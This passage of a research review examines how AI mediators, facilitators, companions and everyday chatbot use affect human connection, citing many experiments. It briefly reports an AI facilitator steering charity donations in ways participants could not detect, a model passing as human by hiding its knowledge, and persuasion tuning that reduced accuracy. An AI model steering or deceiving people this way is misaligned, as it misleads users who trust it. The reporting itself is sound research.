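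The objection is especially strong when the goal is connection. Two relatives who have fallen out over immigration may need to hear how the other came to think that way, rather than get a paragraph they can both sign. A summary can leave that history out. A statement can also win support by being vague. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that seeking endorsement from very large groups might produce short, bland statements, though they say this didn't happen in the small groups.

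They answer the general objection in their 2026 paper. They first presented it in April 2025, before Volpe and Palomo Hernández published, so it isn't a reply to those two critics. They use "common ground" to mean things people accept for the purposes of a conversation, which need not be deep personal beliefs. A mediator could also write "we agree on X but disagree on Y", giving the group an agenda for its next discussion. The group can still reject anything the machine proposes.

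This is a better defense of AI mediation in general than of the version the team tested, which learned to write statements of shared views from the ones people ranked highest. Tessler and colleagues also concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are largely missing when participants never interact. They consider it an open question whether a good policy proposal needs these, but a friendship certainly does. People may be more honest when they are kept apart, though, because nobody in the group can judge them.

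*Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should instead strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation. One way would be to open a meeting with the machine's statement rather than replace the meeting with it.

#### Who agrees to take part

Mediation also helps only those who agree to it. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025) found an "AI penalty" in a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. They were less willing to take part in a discussion that used AI than in one run by humans, and they expected it to be worse. The reluctance was greatest among people who were skeptical of AI. Most people have never tried a discussion of this kind, so the penalty could shrink or grow with experience.

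This doesn't contradict the British results, because the DeepMind team asked people who had turned up, while the German researchers asked people who might stay at home. If skeptics do stay at home, an AI mediator will find common ground among people who are comfortable with AI, which may differ from the common ground of the whole town.

Tessler and colleagues see this distrust as a case of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a computer's judgment even when it is better than a person's. They suggest explaining how the system works and letting participants see and correct its predictions of their preferences. They also cite an automated moderator at Stanford University that participants rated as highly as human moderators on several measures. But those ratings also came from people who had agreed to take part, so they can't show whether explanations would persuade people who had not.

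### Facilitating a live discussion

A facilitator takes part in the conversation, for example by inviting a quiet member to speak or questioning a hasty decision. Researchers often test facilitators with a hidden-profile task, in which the best choice is clear only if people pool what they know. Groups tend to discuss the facts everyone already has, so they often choose badly.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) gave such a task to 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose a city for a sporting event. The full list of 30 facts favored one city, but each person saw only some of them, and those favored another. In some groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever someone addressed it.

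Groups with this facilitator brought up an average of 2.9 more facts than groups without one. Every member contributed something new in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of those without a facilitator. But only 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator, a difference that could be due to chance. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants, didn't significantly improve decisions either, so the difficulty of the task may be partly responsible.

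Alsobay and colleagues also came closer than most to measuring a relationship when they asked people whether they would rather repeat the task with the same group or a new one. Between 77% and 80% chose the same group, whatever kind of facilitation they had received. The AI drew out quiet members but did not noticeably change how attached people were to their group.

#### A facilitator that waits for the right moment

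*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people had to choose the best of three job candidates. After each new message, GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarize the discussion, nudge a quiet member or argue for an alternative. The facilitator spoke only if one of these scored above 70 out of 100, and it dropped its message if somebody wrote in the meantime.

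All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with AI facilitation and 32.6% of groups without it. The rate with AI facilitation did not depend on whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately.

Some of this gain may reflect more agreement instead of better reasoning. A group counted as correct only if its choice was unanimous, and the AI more than quadrupled the odds of unanimity. Groups without AI revealed an average of 1.7 private facts about the best candidate, and groups with private AI messages revealed 1.9, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet the groups with private messages did as well as those in which the AI spoke to everybody, which revealed 2.3. The AI may have helped them partly by persuading a lone holdout to agree.

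Several differences could explain why this facilitator improved decisions when Alsobay and colleagues' didn't. This facilitator used a newer model, chose when to intervene, worked with smaller groups and argued against hasty agreement. Comparing the two experiments can't show which of these differences mattered.

#### Feeling included

People can like an AI facilitator even when it does little for them. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitation didn't significantly increase agreement, perhaps because there was little room for improvement. The median group scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first-round discussion. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the conversation more inclusive, although groups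 with a facilitator took turns no more equally than groups without one.

The facilitators also changed where the money went. In groups with one kind of facilitator, the share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without AI. The transcripts suggest this can happen when the AI repeats one member's unusual proposal in a summary and the proposed number becomes the starting point for everyone else. The researchers hadn't designed the study to test for steering, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But participants would find the steering hard to notice, and they reported more trust in the process under the conditions where it occurred.

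#### Speaking too often

In one part of Parisi and colleagues' study, the facilitator based on Google's Gemini wrote an average of 539 words in each five-minute discussion, while the three people together wrote 116. Other AI facilitators may be similarly talkative. In *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate*, Tsirmpas, Korre and Pavlopoulos (2026) showed short excerpts from online and spoken discussions to ten human experts and six language models. Most of the experts would not have stepped in to most of the discussions. The models chose to step in much more often, usually to praise or encourage people whose conversation was already going well.

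The tests used fairly old open models with simple instructions, so the bias may be weaker in newer ones. It also wasn't universal, since some of the models hardly ever intervened when the task was to predict where a real facilitator had spoken.

Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, found a way to make a facilitator quieter. A model read transcripts of earlier group discussions and the participants' feedback, then wrote a set of rules for itself. Another model compared each new version with the last. The final rules included staying silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, and asking one person one question at a time.

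With these rules, the facilitator spoke about 25% less often than with instructions written by the researchers. Participants reported less friction (1.42 compared with 1.60 on a five-point scale) and felt slightly more comfortable speaking. The groups did a little worse on the tasks, though not significantly. For example, 84% reached a unanimous decision, compared with 88%. Liu and colleagues tested the two versions in separate studies, so the participants may have differed in other ways, and no group worked without a facilitator. The results still suggest that much of what AI facilitators write is unnecessary for a good conversation.

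### Introducing strangers and translating between them

A matchmaking system is supposed to predict whether people who have never met will get on. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested how far this is possible in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). Single people answered more than 100 questions about their traits and preferences, then went on four-minute speed dates. The researchers applied machine learning to the answers to predict how much each person would desire each partner.

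The researchers separated three reasons why, say, Ana might be attracted to Ben. Ana may like most people, Ben may be popular with everybody, or Ana may be drawn to Ben in particular, beyond what those two facts explain. The program predicted 4% to 18% of the differences in how much people liked others in general and 7% to 27% of the differences in how popular they were, but it couldn't predict any of the attraction specific to a pair.

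A matchmaker needs to predict how much two particular people will like each other. If it predicted only how much each person tends to like others and be liked by them, it would mostly recommend popular people to everybody. The program may have failed to predict attraction between particular people because of the questionnaires it was given, not because of how it worked. A system that learned from how people talk would have richer information, but some of what attracts two people to each other may arise only when they meet.

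Matchmaking can also work by suggestion. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid told some pairs with a 30% match score that their score was 90%. The chance that a first message led to a conversation of at least four messages rose from 10% to 17%. For pairs correctly told that they had a 90% match, it was 20%. The score was somewhat informative, but believing it also had a large effect. An AI matchmaker judged by how many conversations it starts could therefore get much of its success from sounding confident.

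Introductions can have lasting consequences even without romance. *A causal test of the strength of weak ties* (2022), by Karthik Rajkumar and colleagues, analyzed experiments in which the professional network LinkedIn randomly varied its suggestions of new contacts for over 20 million people. Adding moderately distant acquaintances through these suggestions helped people change jobs more than adding close contacts did. However, the outcome measured was a new job, and people may never have met some of their LinkedIn contacts.

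A friend-finding service should have to do better than random pairing. In Li's study, a third of randomly paired students exchanged contact details. A fair test would introduce some people to a match chosen by AI and others to one chosen at random, ask both groups to meet equally often, and count who is still in touch a year later. Without the random group, the service might get credit for friendships that came from regular contact.

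#### Translation

Translation removes a barrier without predicting anything about the people, so it may be a more dependable way to connect them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019) that better machine translation on eBay raised exports through the site by about 11%. However, buying something online takes much less mutual understanding than making a friend.

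In a laboratory study, *Effects of machine translation on collaborative work* (2006), Naomi Yamashita and Toru Ishida had pairs of people describe abstract figures to each other. People who share a language soon settle on a short name for a figure, such as "the skater". Machine translation disrupted this, because a name could be translated differently when the partner repeated it or when someone shortened it. Current systems translate far better and can use the whole conversation as context, so this problem should be much smaller. Still, friends rely heavily on nicknames, jokes and half-finished sentences, so a test of live translation should check whether it conveys these.

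Some people need help even within one language. Sharoff describes iDem, a European project that rewrites official text for migrants, elderly people and people with intellectual disabilities. For example, it turns a sentence about "life expectancy at birth" into one about how long babies were expected to live. In a sample of documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations, 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying. This shows a need for simpler text, but to test whether it helps people take part, a trial would have to count how many more of them then joined the discussion.

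### Human attention as a limit

A language model can read thousands of opinions at once, whereas people in a meeting have to speak one at a time. If 1,000 residents each wrote 100 words about a new road, one person would need nearly seven hours to read them all. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing a crowd this size into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground within each group, and then combining the groups' statements ten at a time. Residents could check the statement at each level.

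The AI reduces the time it takes to hear from everyone, but each person still has to take part. At 15 minutes a question, 20 questions would take each person five hours. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *HABERMOLT* that human attention is the limiting factor in AI-mediated discussion. They built a public website where an AI agent interviews a person, remembers their views and joins discussions on their behalf.

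Their results show a drawback of saving attention this way. Opinions that the agents wrote from memory were more alike than opinions based on a fresh interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Longer profiles of the users didn't make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is tentative because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, but the agents may have filled gaps in their information about people with the model's usual views.

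The limit is even harder to avoid in relationships, where other people's attention is much of what a person wants. Communication researcher Jeffrey Hall estimated in 2018 that it takes roughly 50 hours together to turn an acquaintance into a casual friend, and more than 200 to become close friends. An agent can't spend those hours for anyone, because two people don't get to know each other better when their agents chat. Coaching, translation and good introductions might make the hours more rewarding, but people would still have to find the time.

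## Measuring what everyday AI use does to time with other people

Most people who open ChatGPT want practical help, such as a recipe, a tidier email or an explanation of a noisy boiler, rather than a companion or mediator. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used software to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations without anyone reading them. Nearly 80% of use was practical guidance, information-seeking or writing. Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages, and games and role play for 0.4%.

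A rival ranking from 2025 put therapy and companionship first, but its author collected examples by hand from sites like Reddit and Quora. People are probably more likely to post about a chatbot that helped them through a divorce than about one that fixed a spreadsheet. Still, 1.9% of the 2.6 billion messages users were sending each day in June 2025 is about 50 million. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that companion-like use is gradually increasing, though it remains less common than other kinds.

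Much of the practical use is unrelated to work. Non-work messages rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later, and Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that work's share kept falling through December 2025. These figures cover only individual accounts, so they probably underrepresent business use, according to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later paper with the same title as Chatterji and colleagues', reports that personal use makes up 55% to 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with health and wellness a leading topic. When AI answers a question that a person would once have answered, that person could easily have been a parent or friend rather than a colleague.

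### Two opposed predictions

The hopeful prediction is that practical AI is good for relationships because people who finish their chores sooner have more time for friends.

The other prediction is that AI displaces contact with other people. A person who asks AI about the boiler doesn't call the uncle who knows about boilers, and so doesn't hear about his hip operation. AI can also displace unplanned contact by taking over a task that used to involve other people. Psychologists have found that even brief conversations with near-strangers can improve mood and strengthen a sense of belonging.

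If AI disappeared, people should work longer and see less of each other if it had mainly been freeing time, but see more of each other if it had mainly been displacing contact. Both effects could occur in the same week, and a measurement would then show only the difference between them.

Surveys can't settle this because, as with companions, loneliness may cause heavy use as well as result from it. Something else, such as moving to a new city, could also cause both. Repeated surveys can show which came first, but they can't rule out a shared cause. Trials that give AI to people who are new to it avoid these problems, but they capture only the first weeks of use, and such people are getting harder to find.

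A deactivation experiment randomly assigns some AI users to stop using AI. This makes the groups alike at the start, apart from chance differences, so a later difference between them should come from the break. But two weeks without AI isn't the same as never having had it. Someone who stopped calling an uncle two years ago may not start again within two weeks.

### Two weeks without AI

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, Dora Zhao of Stanford University and colleagues report an experiment with 625 American ChatGPT users. The team randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and the other 319 for one day. All of them had been using ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, and 84% used it most often for productivity. Only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal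 reflection.

The control group's one-day break made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected. It was also meant to keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

To enforce the break, participants installed a browser extension that blocked 36 AI sites. The extension also checked each person's list of recent ChatGPT conversations, which includes those held on a phone. It couldn't detect chats with other assistants on other devices, so the researchers relied on participants to report those. Participants earned $80 for completing the two-week break and $5.71 for the one-day break. Of those who finished the study, 81% of the two-week group and 92% of the one-day group kept to the rules.

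The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after the break | 0.16 lower | Yes |
| Feeling of social support | 0.10 higher | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 higher | Yes |
| Number of people dealt with each day | 0.15 higher | Yes |
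| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 higher | No |
| Time spent socializing each day | 0.13 higher | No |
| Time spent working each day | 0.05 lower | No |

Mood and general well-being didn't differ significantly either.

On the twenty-question UCLA scale, a difference of 0.10 standard deviations is about one point, the same as changing one answer from "sometimes" to "rarely". Few people would notice this in themselves, but it matters more across a population. If everyone's loneliness fell by that much, the share of people above the current cutoff for the loneliest 10% would fall to about 8.4%, or 16,000 fewer people per million (assuming scores follow a bell curve).

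The average difference in time spent socializing over the two weeks, 0.13 standard deviations, could be due to chance, but the difference grew by about 0.024 standard deviations a day, and that growth was clearly significant. A straight line with that slope and average starts near zero and ends close to 0.3. One would expect this pattern if people need a few days to get back in touch and make plans, but two weeks is too short to show whether the growth would have continued.

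People didn't report working longer or socializing less without AI, which gives little support to the hopeful prediction. But many employees work fixed hours, so losing AI might instead have reduced how much they got done.

At the end, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed. About 42% said they had improved, another 42% said they had changed little or not at all, and 9% described a mixed or worse experience. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues, but only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked AI. Slightly more, 9.2%, said that spending less time on their devices gave them more free time or fewer distractions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that contact increased than that it increased because people needed help.

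### Account age and daily use

Daily time spent using AI made no difference to how much loneliness fell when people took a break from it. This suggests that AI doesn't displace contact simply by taking up time, since the heaviest users would then have gained most from stopping. Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts longer. The fall was about 0.2 standard deviations, twice the average effect, for someone whose account was one standard deviation older than average, and close to zero for someone whose account was one standard deviation newer than average.

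Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI gradually becomes part of people's routines. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Someone who uses AI for twenty small tasks may have given up more chances to ask other people than someone who uses it for two hours a day on one report. However, OpenAI counts every kind of task a user has ever tried, so the count can only rise and doesn't show how many tasks have become habits.

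Other, more mundane explanations are possible. Account age was not randomly assigned, so people who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ from later users in their jobs or personalities. Participants also estimated their own daily use, and inaccurate estimates could hide a real link with loneliness.

### How far to trust the result

The study included only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which leaves out those who depend on it most and may overrepresent those who already wanted a break.

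Participants also knew whether they were giving up AI for a day or for two weeks, since this could not be hidden from them. People who believe that time offline is good for them may report feeling less lonely because they expect to. Expectation probably doesn't explain the whole result, though, because it should also have led participants to report better moods, which they didn't.

More worryingly, at the follow-up two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported using AI considerably less than the control group. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the two groups' use didn't differ significantly. The records are too variable to rule out a real reduction, but participants may have given answers they thought fit the study. If so, they may also have done this when reporting their loneliness.

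The study was also small for the effect it found. Dolan (2026) notes in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the team designed it to detect a difference of at least 0.30 standard deviations. The reported probabilities imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19 for the effect during the break and 0.03 to 0.30 for the effect afterward. These ranges overlap too much to show that the benefit grew after people went back to AI. If the true effect is 0.10, an identical study would find a significant result only about 60% of the time.

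The researchers also changed their main analysis. They had registered a plan to compare the groups at the end of the break but instead used all the surveys taken along the way. The original method gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction.

Dropout was uneven despite the one-day break. About 86% of the two-week group finished, compared with 74% of the control group, perhaps because only one group had $80 at stake. Uneven dropout could explain the whole effect in a simple comparison of finishers only if the extra people who left the control group had become about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect. Only about 70% of the original participants answered the follow-up, so the 0.16 figure is less reliable than the 0.10 figure.

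The researchers also tested whether extra contact caused the fall in loneliness, using a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. More time socializing after one week accounted for a fall of 0.025 standard deviations by the end of the study, and greater satisfaction with social contact accounted for 0.054. The team calls the analysis exploratory. The researchers randomly assigned the break from AI but not the socializing, and people who feel less lonely for some other reason may go out more and enjoy it more.

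OpenAI funded the participant payments through a research grant but had no part in the study's design or analysis. The company probably would not have wanted this result.

The result still has some value despite these problems. The outcomes closest to social contact all moved in the same direction, and when Fréget and colleagues ran a trial that added personal AI conversations to people's days, they found the opposite change, as displacement would predict. Everyday AI use probably reduces contact slightly, but the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

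### Giving up Facebook

Researchers had already used the same method on social media. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues asked people to leave either Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, while control groups left for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

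The 0.10 figure for giving up AI measures loneliness, while the 0.06 figure for giving up Facebook measures mood, so comparing them doesn't show that giving up AI helps more. The AI experiment found no significant effect on mood. At the follow-up, its estimate was an improvement of 0.076 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.07 worse to 0.22 better. That range includes an effect as large as Facebook's, so the two experiments don't show that AI and Facebook affect mood differently.

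An earlier Facebook experiment, published in 2020, is a closer comparison because it looked at how people used the time they gained. Four weeks without Facebook freed about an hour a day, and people spent some of it with friends and family and some of it watching television alone. Facebook therefore displaced some time with other people even though it didn't do tasks for them. AI may be new in that it also removes reasons to ask for help.

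### Would more able AI displace more contact?

Displacement gives the scaling-limited view an unexpectedly hopeful side. If AI takes away occasions for contact, a limit on its growth might protect the ones that remain. The argument has four steps:

1. Asking each other for practical help keeps people in contact.
2. Today's AI replaces some of those requests.
3. More able AI would replace more of them.
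4. A limit on AI's abilities would therefore preserve contact that would otherwise disappear.

As AI improves, it could displace more time with other people by removing reasons to turn to them. People still ask a colleague when AI doesn't know how the office works, or a friend when its advice sounds generic. Zhao and colleagues expect AI to displace a wider range of activities than earlier technologies did, because it can do so many different things.

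The experiment gives modest support to the claim that today's AI replaces contact, and weaker support to the idea that requests for help are the reason. It compared current AI with no AI, so it doesn't test whether better AI would replace more contact. Suppose someone used to ask other people for help ten times a week and now takes four of those questions to AI. Removing AI might bring the four back. A better model might take three of the remaining six, or it might take none, because the person asks those six by phoning a sister who likes being asked. Current AI can already supply a good recipe, so a better model wouldn't make a call to a parent about dinner any less necessary. If a better model saved whole afternoons, people might spend enough of that time together to more than make up for the contact it replaced.

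Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) come closest to a direct test in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*. They gave 248 office workers short descriptions of a task due that day, such as preparing a presentation, and asked how much they would want a colleague's feedback. When the description said they were using AI, the workers rated their desire for feedback 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was small and not statistically significant for looking up information.

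Some descriptions gave the AI access to the company's documents, past projects and messages. If better AI displaces more contact, this version should have lowered the scores further. The difference was only 0.03 points and could easily be due to chance. Chow and colleagues nevertheless expect people to ask each other for less help as AI's answers improve. That is a guess for now, but it could be right, since a better-informed assistant isn't the same as a more intelligent one, and people's predictions about an imaginary office may not match what they do in a real one.

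Another problem with the last step is that contact could keep shrinking after AI stopped improving. If the link with account age reflects growing habits, displacement will increase as today's users find more uses for the models they already have. A limit would also not restore the contact that people have already lost.

Changing how people use AI might protect more contact between people than limiting what AI can do. In Chow and colleagues' experiment, people were more willing to involve a colleague when they used AI in a shared workspace where the colleague could see the conversation. Willingness scores were about 0.31 points higher than with private use and only about 0.09 points lower than with no AI at all. The colleague would have to read the whole conversation, but participants explained that they wouldn't have to describe the problem from scratch and that the colleague could see they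 had already tried.

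## Testing whether social effects depend on model size and cost

A limit on scaling could restrict AI's social uses in three ways. Future models might comfort people or mediate between them less well than hoped, companies might charge more for the models, or they might reserve scarce computing power for customers who pay more.

Older models have already had social effects. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-70B caused people to become attached to it, and in another, the Habermas Machine, which used a version of a 2022 model, outperformed human mediators. But neither experiment compared models of different sizes, so neither shows whether a larger model would have had a stronger effect.

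### Political persuasion

The best experiments that test how model size affects people's responses are about politics. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write messages on ten US political issues. They randomly assigned 25,982 American adults to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points, and one from a model with ten times as many parameters moved it about 2.9 points more. The leading models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

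The team then scored the messages for whether they were coherent, on topic and on the assigned side. Larger models met these criteria more reliably, and once the team adjusted for this, model size no longer had a significant effect. The leading models already had perfect scores, so the team expected further scaling to add little. This analysis is more tentative than the main result because the team hadn't planned it.

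Their next study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested conversations with 19 models in a sample of 76,977 UK adults. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a single written message. The table shows how much different changes increased persuasion.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
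|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| A later version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Selecting replies for persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same gain, so the ceiling that the team expected for single messages hasn't appeared in conversations. However, for models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, the estimated gain was only 0.3 points per tenfold increase, and the true gain could easily be zero.

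Post-training made a larger difference. The two versions of GPT-4o were 3.5 points apart. At 1.6 points per tenfold increase in compute, matching that gap would take about 160 times as much compute. The fast and slow projections for OpenAI's largest training run in 2030 differ about ninefold in compute, or 1.5 points of persuasion at that rate. That is a long extrapolation, but the effect of a slowdown would have to be more than twice as large to match the gap between the two GPT-4o versions.

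Persuasion is only a proxy for connection. A model can change someone's view of a tax in nine minutes without making that person feel closer to anyone. The methods that work may also differ. Packing a conversation with facts was the most persuasive strategy, while deep canvassing, in which a canvasser listens without judging and trades personal stories, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive. Yet someone whose father has just died would probably prefer a listener to a list of facts. These experiments show that training and instructions can matter more than model size in changing how people respond, but the balance could be different for comforting them.

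### Empathy, conversation and social reasoning

Studies of empathy are smaller and harder to interpret. In *The Pursuit of Empathy*, BN, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) asked 116 people to rate replies to fictional people with post-traumatic stress disorder. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a leading model from 2024, won 72 of 96 comparisons with eight models of 0.5 to 5 billion parameters. The team suggests that small models may have an "empathy ceiling."

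Several features of the study favored Claude. Claude's instructions included background about each person, while the small models received only the person's message. The team also screened raters partly by whether they agreed with a language model's ratings. Even so, the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, occasionally matched or beat Claude, while some larger models from other families never did. Very small models are probably worse at this, but the study can't show whether a leading model would improve if it were ten times larger.

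Small models can also learn from large ones. In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on larger models' empathetic replies. The trained versions won more than 90% of comparisons with the original small models, though another model judged the comparisons. If training transfers this skill, a developer needs the large model only once, to generate examples, and can serve users with the small one.

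The largest test with real companion users comes from Chai, which runs a companion app and has an interest in the result. Chai gave separate groups of at least 10,000 users different chatbots for 30 days. One chatbot combined three models of 6 to 13 billion parameters, picking one at random to write each reply. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that this chatbot kept users engaged longer than GPT-3.5, which has 175 billion parameters, and brought more of them back. The combined chatbot used about a twentieth as much compute to run.

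On its own, each of the three small models was less engaging than GPT-3.5, so size seemed to matter until Chai found another way to vary the conversations. Chai had also trained the small models for entertaining conversation, an advantage GPT-3.5 lacked. Engagement here means time spent in the app, which can rise without users becoming less lonely.

#### Sounding human

Instructions alone can change how often people mistake a model for a human. In a three-party Turing test, a judge chats with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) reports that GPT-4.5 and Llama-3.1-405B both passed when told to adopt a humanlike persona, but did not pass reliably without it. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) reports that among online participants, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 75.5% of the time with the persona and 42.1% without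 it. Among students, they did so 69.2% of the time with the persona and 27.7% without it.

The persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to seem human. The model was also instructed not to show broad knowledge of the world, so it succeeded partly by hiding something it had gained from scaling. But passing for a human stranger is a limited social skill, and an honest companion wouldn't use it.

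#### Knowing what someone else believes

Larger models might still understand people better. Psychologists often test this understanding with a story in which somebody moves an object while its owner is away. A child has to separate the owner's belief from the truth to predict where the owner will look. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open models on 192 versions of such stories. Larger models did better when the owner had missed the move but worse when the owner had seen it.

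The likely reason is the word "thinks". People often say that someone "thinks" something when it isn't true, and models appear to learn this pattern. So if the owner watched the book being moved, asking where the owner *thinks* it is pushes a model toward the wrong place. The researchers traced this effect to a direction in the model's internal numbers, but they caution that it doesn't rule out real reasoning about beliefs. No people took part in the test, so it can't show whether a larger model would be better company. But it does give a reason not to treat scores on false-belief stories alone as evidence that social understanding grows with size.

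*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, reaches a similar conclusion about games and other strategic situations. It finds that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard methods of extended reasoning reliably improve coordination.

### Memory, voice and arranging a dinner

Some social features may need stronger models even if a comforting reply doesn't.

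A chatbot's memory of its users depends heavily on storage and running costs. A founder of Character.AI, quoted in Finxter's *Character.AI*, said that its early system could take in only a few thousand tokens, so a "lifelong friend" remembered about the last half hour. Many people still used it for hours a day. A company can now save notes about a user and look up the relevant ones before each reply. Even a modest model can use these notes to remember the name of a user's sister, though a stronger model might be better at choosing which notes matter or noticing that the user has stopped mentioning her.

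The case for voice is weaker. In the trial by MIT and OpenAI, speaking to ChatGPT instead of typing made no significant difference to loneliness or time spent with other people. Better voices would make AI easier to use for people who can't type, but the trial gives little reason to expect them to make users less lonely.

An agent that brings people together needs the most ability. To arrange dinner for six friends, it might have to read calendars, message everyone, handle two changes of mind and book a table. If that takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes the job without a mistake only 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds 82% of the time. Because small gains in reliability matter so much, a limit on ability could hold back this kind of AI facilitation more than it holds back companions. Even so, the friends could use an ordinary scheduling poll. A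 better agent would save them some messages, but it couldn't help if they had no free evenings.

### Why social skill is hard to train

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check results, and whether someone's friendships improved is difficult to check in three ways.

Loneliness scores are slow to arrive. The mathematics training by Cheng and colleagues took 200 rounds of updates. If a developer had to wait a month for loneliness scores before each round, 200 rounds would take nearly 17 years.

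Loneliness scores are also noisy. If talking to one version of a model instead of another lowers loneliness by 0.1 standard deviations, the choice of version explains only about a quarter of one percent of the variation in people's scores. The rest comes from new jobs, breakups, illness and other influences. Ratings of individual replies are noisy as well. BN and colleagues found that people differed widely in how empathic they judged the same reply to be, and that automatic measures of text quality did not reliably predict those judgments.

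Instant ratings can be a misleading substitute for measuring long-term effects. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial found warm models more engaging than cold ones at first, but were no better off with them after a month. A developer who trained on first impressions would have chosen the warm version. Chai used engagement as a proxy for the quality of replies, which is convenient because an app records engagement automatically.

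Researchers can measure persuasion quickly by asking people their opinion just before and just after a conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts changes of opinion. They then had a chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to persuade most. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, only 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained, so the effect measured right after a conversation was larger than the lasting one.

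A developer could try the same method with loneliness by training a model to predict from this week's conversations how lonely someone will be next month. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations between two versions takes about 12,500 people. Paying each of them $80 would cost $1 million, a small amount for a company that spends tens of billions on computing. The harder problem is working out from one monthly score which of a thousand replies helped.

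More compute doesn't solve this problem, because it lets a developer train harder on whatever the reward measures. If the reward measures time in the app, a more heavily trained companion could be worse for its users. A lack of good measurements may therefore limit AI's social skill long before chip supply does.

### The monthly cost of a heavy user

If scaling became more expensive, companies might pass the cost on to users. How much that matters depends on how much computing a conversation takes.

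For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 244 users of Character.AI donated 4,363 chat sessions containing 413,509 messages, or about 95 messages per session. A heavy user might have two such sessions a day, or 5,700 messages a month, of which the AI would write 2,850. At 25 seconds a message, the two sessions would take about 80 minutes, the average daily use that Character.AI's chief executive gave in The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*.

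MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* describes a survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, in which only 15% logged on every day and over 90% kept sessions under an hour.

Suppose the user writes 30 tokens at a time and the AI writes 100. Before each reply, the model also has to read its instructions and the conversation so far, say 4,000 tokens on average. Over a month, it reads 11.4 million tokens and writes 285,000. Companies can save money by storing the results of processing earlier text and reusing them.

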